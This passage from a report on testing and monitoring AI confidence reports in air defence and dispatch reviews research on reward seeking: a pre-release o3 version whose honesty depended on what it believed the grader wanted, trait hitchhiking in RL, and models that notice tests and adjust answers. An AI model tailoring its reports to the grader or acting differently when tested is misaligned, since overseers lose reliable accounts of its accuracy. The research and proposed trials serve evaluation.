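The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. These were intermediate versions, not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the result may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate the work on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

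One explanation for how such habits spread is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tends to accompany a high score. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be read from the response itself, such as a confident tone, the change in its average level after a training step is

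ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s measures how strongly a response shows the trait and ω is the factor by which training changed that response's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers sound certain. They are right more often than the others, so a training step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the rest by 0.8. The share that sound certain rises from 50% to 60%, although nobody rewarded the tone. The new confidence can then appear in wrong answers too.

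Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a very small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the model was rewarded only for right answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. An aid with this habit might adopt a dispatcher's mistaken guess and present it as an independent finding. Testers can check for this by entering the same case with different guesses and comparing the answers and stated confidence.

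Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A blog post, *Physics of RL*, uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes AI models more likely to aim for the grader's approval. They can practice a trick that suits one task only on that task, whereas working out what the grader wants can help on every task. The post acknowledges that its mathematical model makes unrealistic assumptions, including that skills learned without thinking about reward don't help an AI model that does think about it.

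When a model is trained by reward to assess itself, the danger is in cases that the grader scores wrongly or never sees. A proper scoring rule gives the highest expected reward for reporting the true probability, but only if the answer key is right. Suppose a hospital's records list every patient who received antibiotics as having had sepsis. A model trained on those records gets the most reward for predicting the recorded diagnosis, and it will appear well calibrated when tested against the same records. Testers need some cases that independent experts have judged without seeing the records.

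Evaluators could also adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether the grader prefers high confidence. If the copies state different confidence in the same answers, their reports depend partly on those beliefs. Stating the grader's preference in the model's instructions is a weaker test, because the researchers found that models sometimes recognize that they are being tested this way and adjust their answers.

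### A trial with operators

Even a truthful report may not help the person who reads it. To test whether it does, researchers would need to put trained operators in a realistic simulator, with the time limits they face on the job. They would plant system failures, such as a friendly jet labeled as a missile or an IFF display showing old replies. The reliability message should appear for only some of these failures, as often as the real system would catch them, so that the trial also measures what happens when the system fails without warning.

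Researchers would randomly assign crews to three groups. One would see the system's real warnings, one would see no warnings, and one would see warnings that look the same and appear as often but are unrelated to whether the system is right. The third group is needed because any warning may make people slow down and look again. If the unrelated warnings help as much as the real ones, the benefit comes from the interruption and not from the information in the warnings.

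Researchers should mainly measure how good operators' decisions are, weighting each kind of mistake by its harm, and how long the decisions take. They should report results separately for cases where the system was confidently wrong, because a message about the system's limits could improve decisions on average but make them worse in those cases.

Such a trial would be expensive because it would need many crews. Suppose crews catch 50% of planted failures without a message, 60% with the uninformative one and 70% with the real one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between no message and the real one, researchers need about 93 failures per group. To detect the difference between the real message and the uninformative one, they need about 360 per group. Crews who meet many failures will start to expect them, so researchers can plant only a few per crew and would need a hundred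 crews or more in each group.

Several experiments have some of these features.

| Experiment | Trained operators | Time pressure | Comparison without the message | Uninformative message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter, icing display | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jabbour and colleagues, deferral message | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Uncrewed vehicles, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bryant and Smith, delayed map | No | Yes | Only in an earlier round | No |

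In all four studies, the system was sometimes wrong or out of date. McGuirl and Sarter came closest, and their experiment would be fairly easy to extend by adding a third group of pilots, who could see a confidence trend recorded on a different approach. That trend would look realistic but contain no information about the current approach. However, their pilots flew without the rest of a crew. The Navy's TADMUS experiment had whole teams working in real time, but it tested a complete display and did not isolate any message about reliability.

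### Checks in service

Once a system is in use, its owner should record each answer with its stated confidence, the software version, the conditions, what the operator did and how the case turned out. Such a log can quickly reveal a large loss of calibration. If a system is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, it will make 20 or more errors in 100 such answers only about once in 500 times. Rare errors still take thousands of cases to detect, so the log can't replace testing before use.

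In many cases, no one finds out whether the system's answer was right. A missile crew that holds its fire, for example, may never learn what the contact was. Leaving these cases out can make a system look much better than it is. Suppose a log holds 1,000 answers given at 95% confidence, and the owner knows the outcome of 700, of which 665 were right. The system's accuracy on those 700 is 95%, but its accuracy on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%, depending on the other 300.

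The owner can narrow that range by investigating a random sample of the unknown cases. If 51 of 60 prove right, the best estimate for all 1,000 is 92%. An ambulance service could do this by checking hospital and death records for some of the callers its software rated low risk. Where the truth can't be recovered, as with a contact that flew away, the owner should report the range as well as the figure for known cases.

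Finding a fault helps only if the people on duty hear about it. Test results on Patriot's misclassifications never changed how crews trained, and the crew on duty in *Gettysburg* did not know that the IFF system, which had been having trouble for weeks, had failed. Each shift should therefore give the next a list of faults. Each entry should say what is unreliable, how the fault looks on the screen and what to do instead, for example "IFF may show old replies. Do not treat silence as a sign of an enemy. Confirm by radio." The entry should stay on the list until the repair has passed a test, or more than one if the fault is intermittent.

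Supervisors can check whether the list works by asking a few operators, an hour into a shift, which faults are open and what they would do differently because of them.
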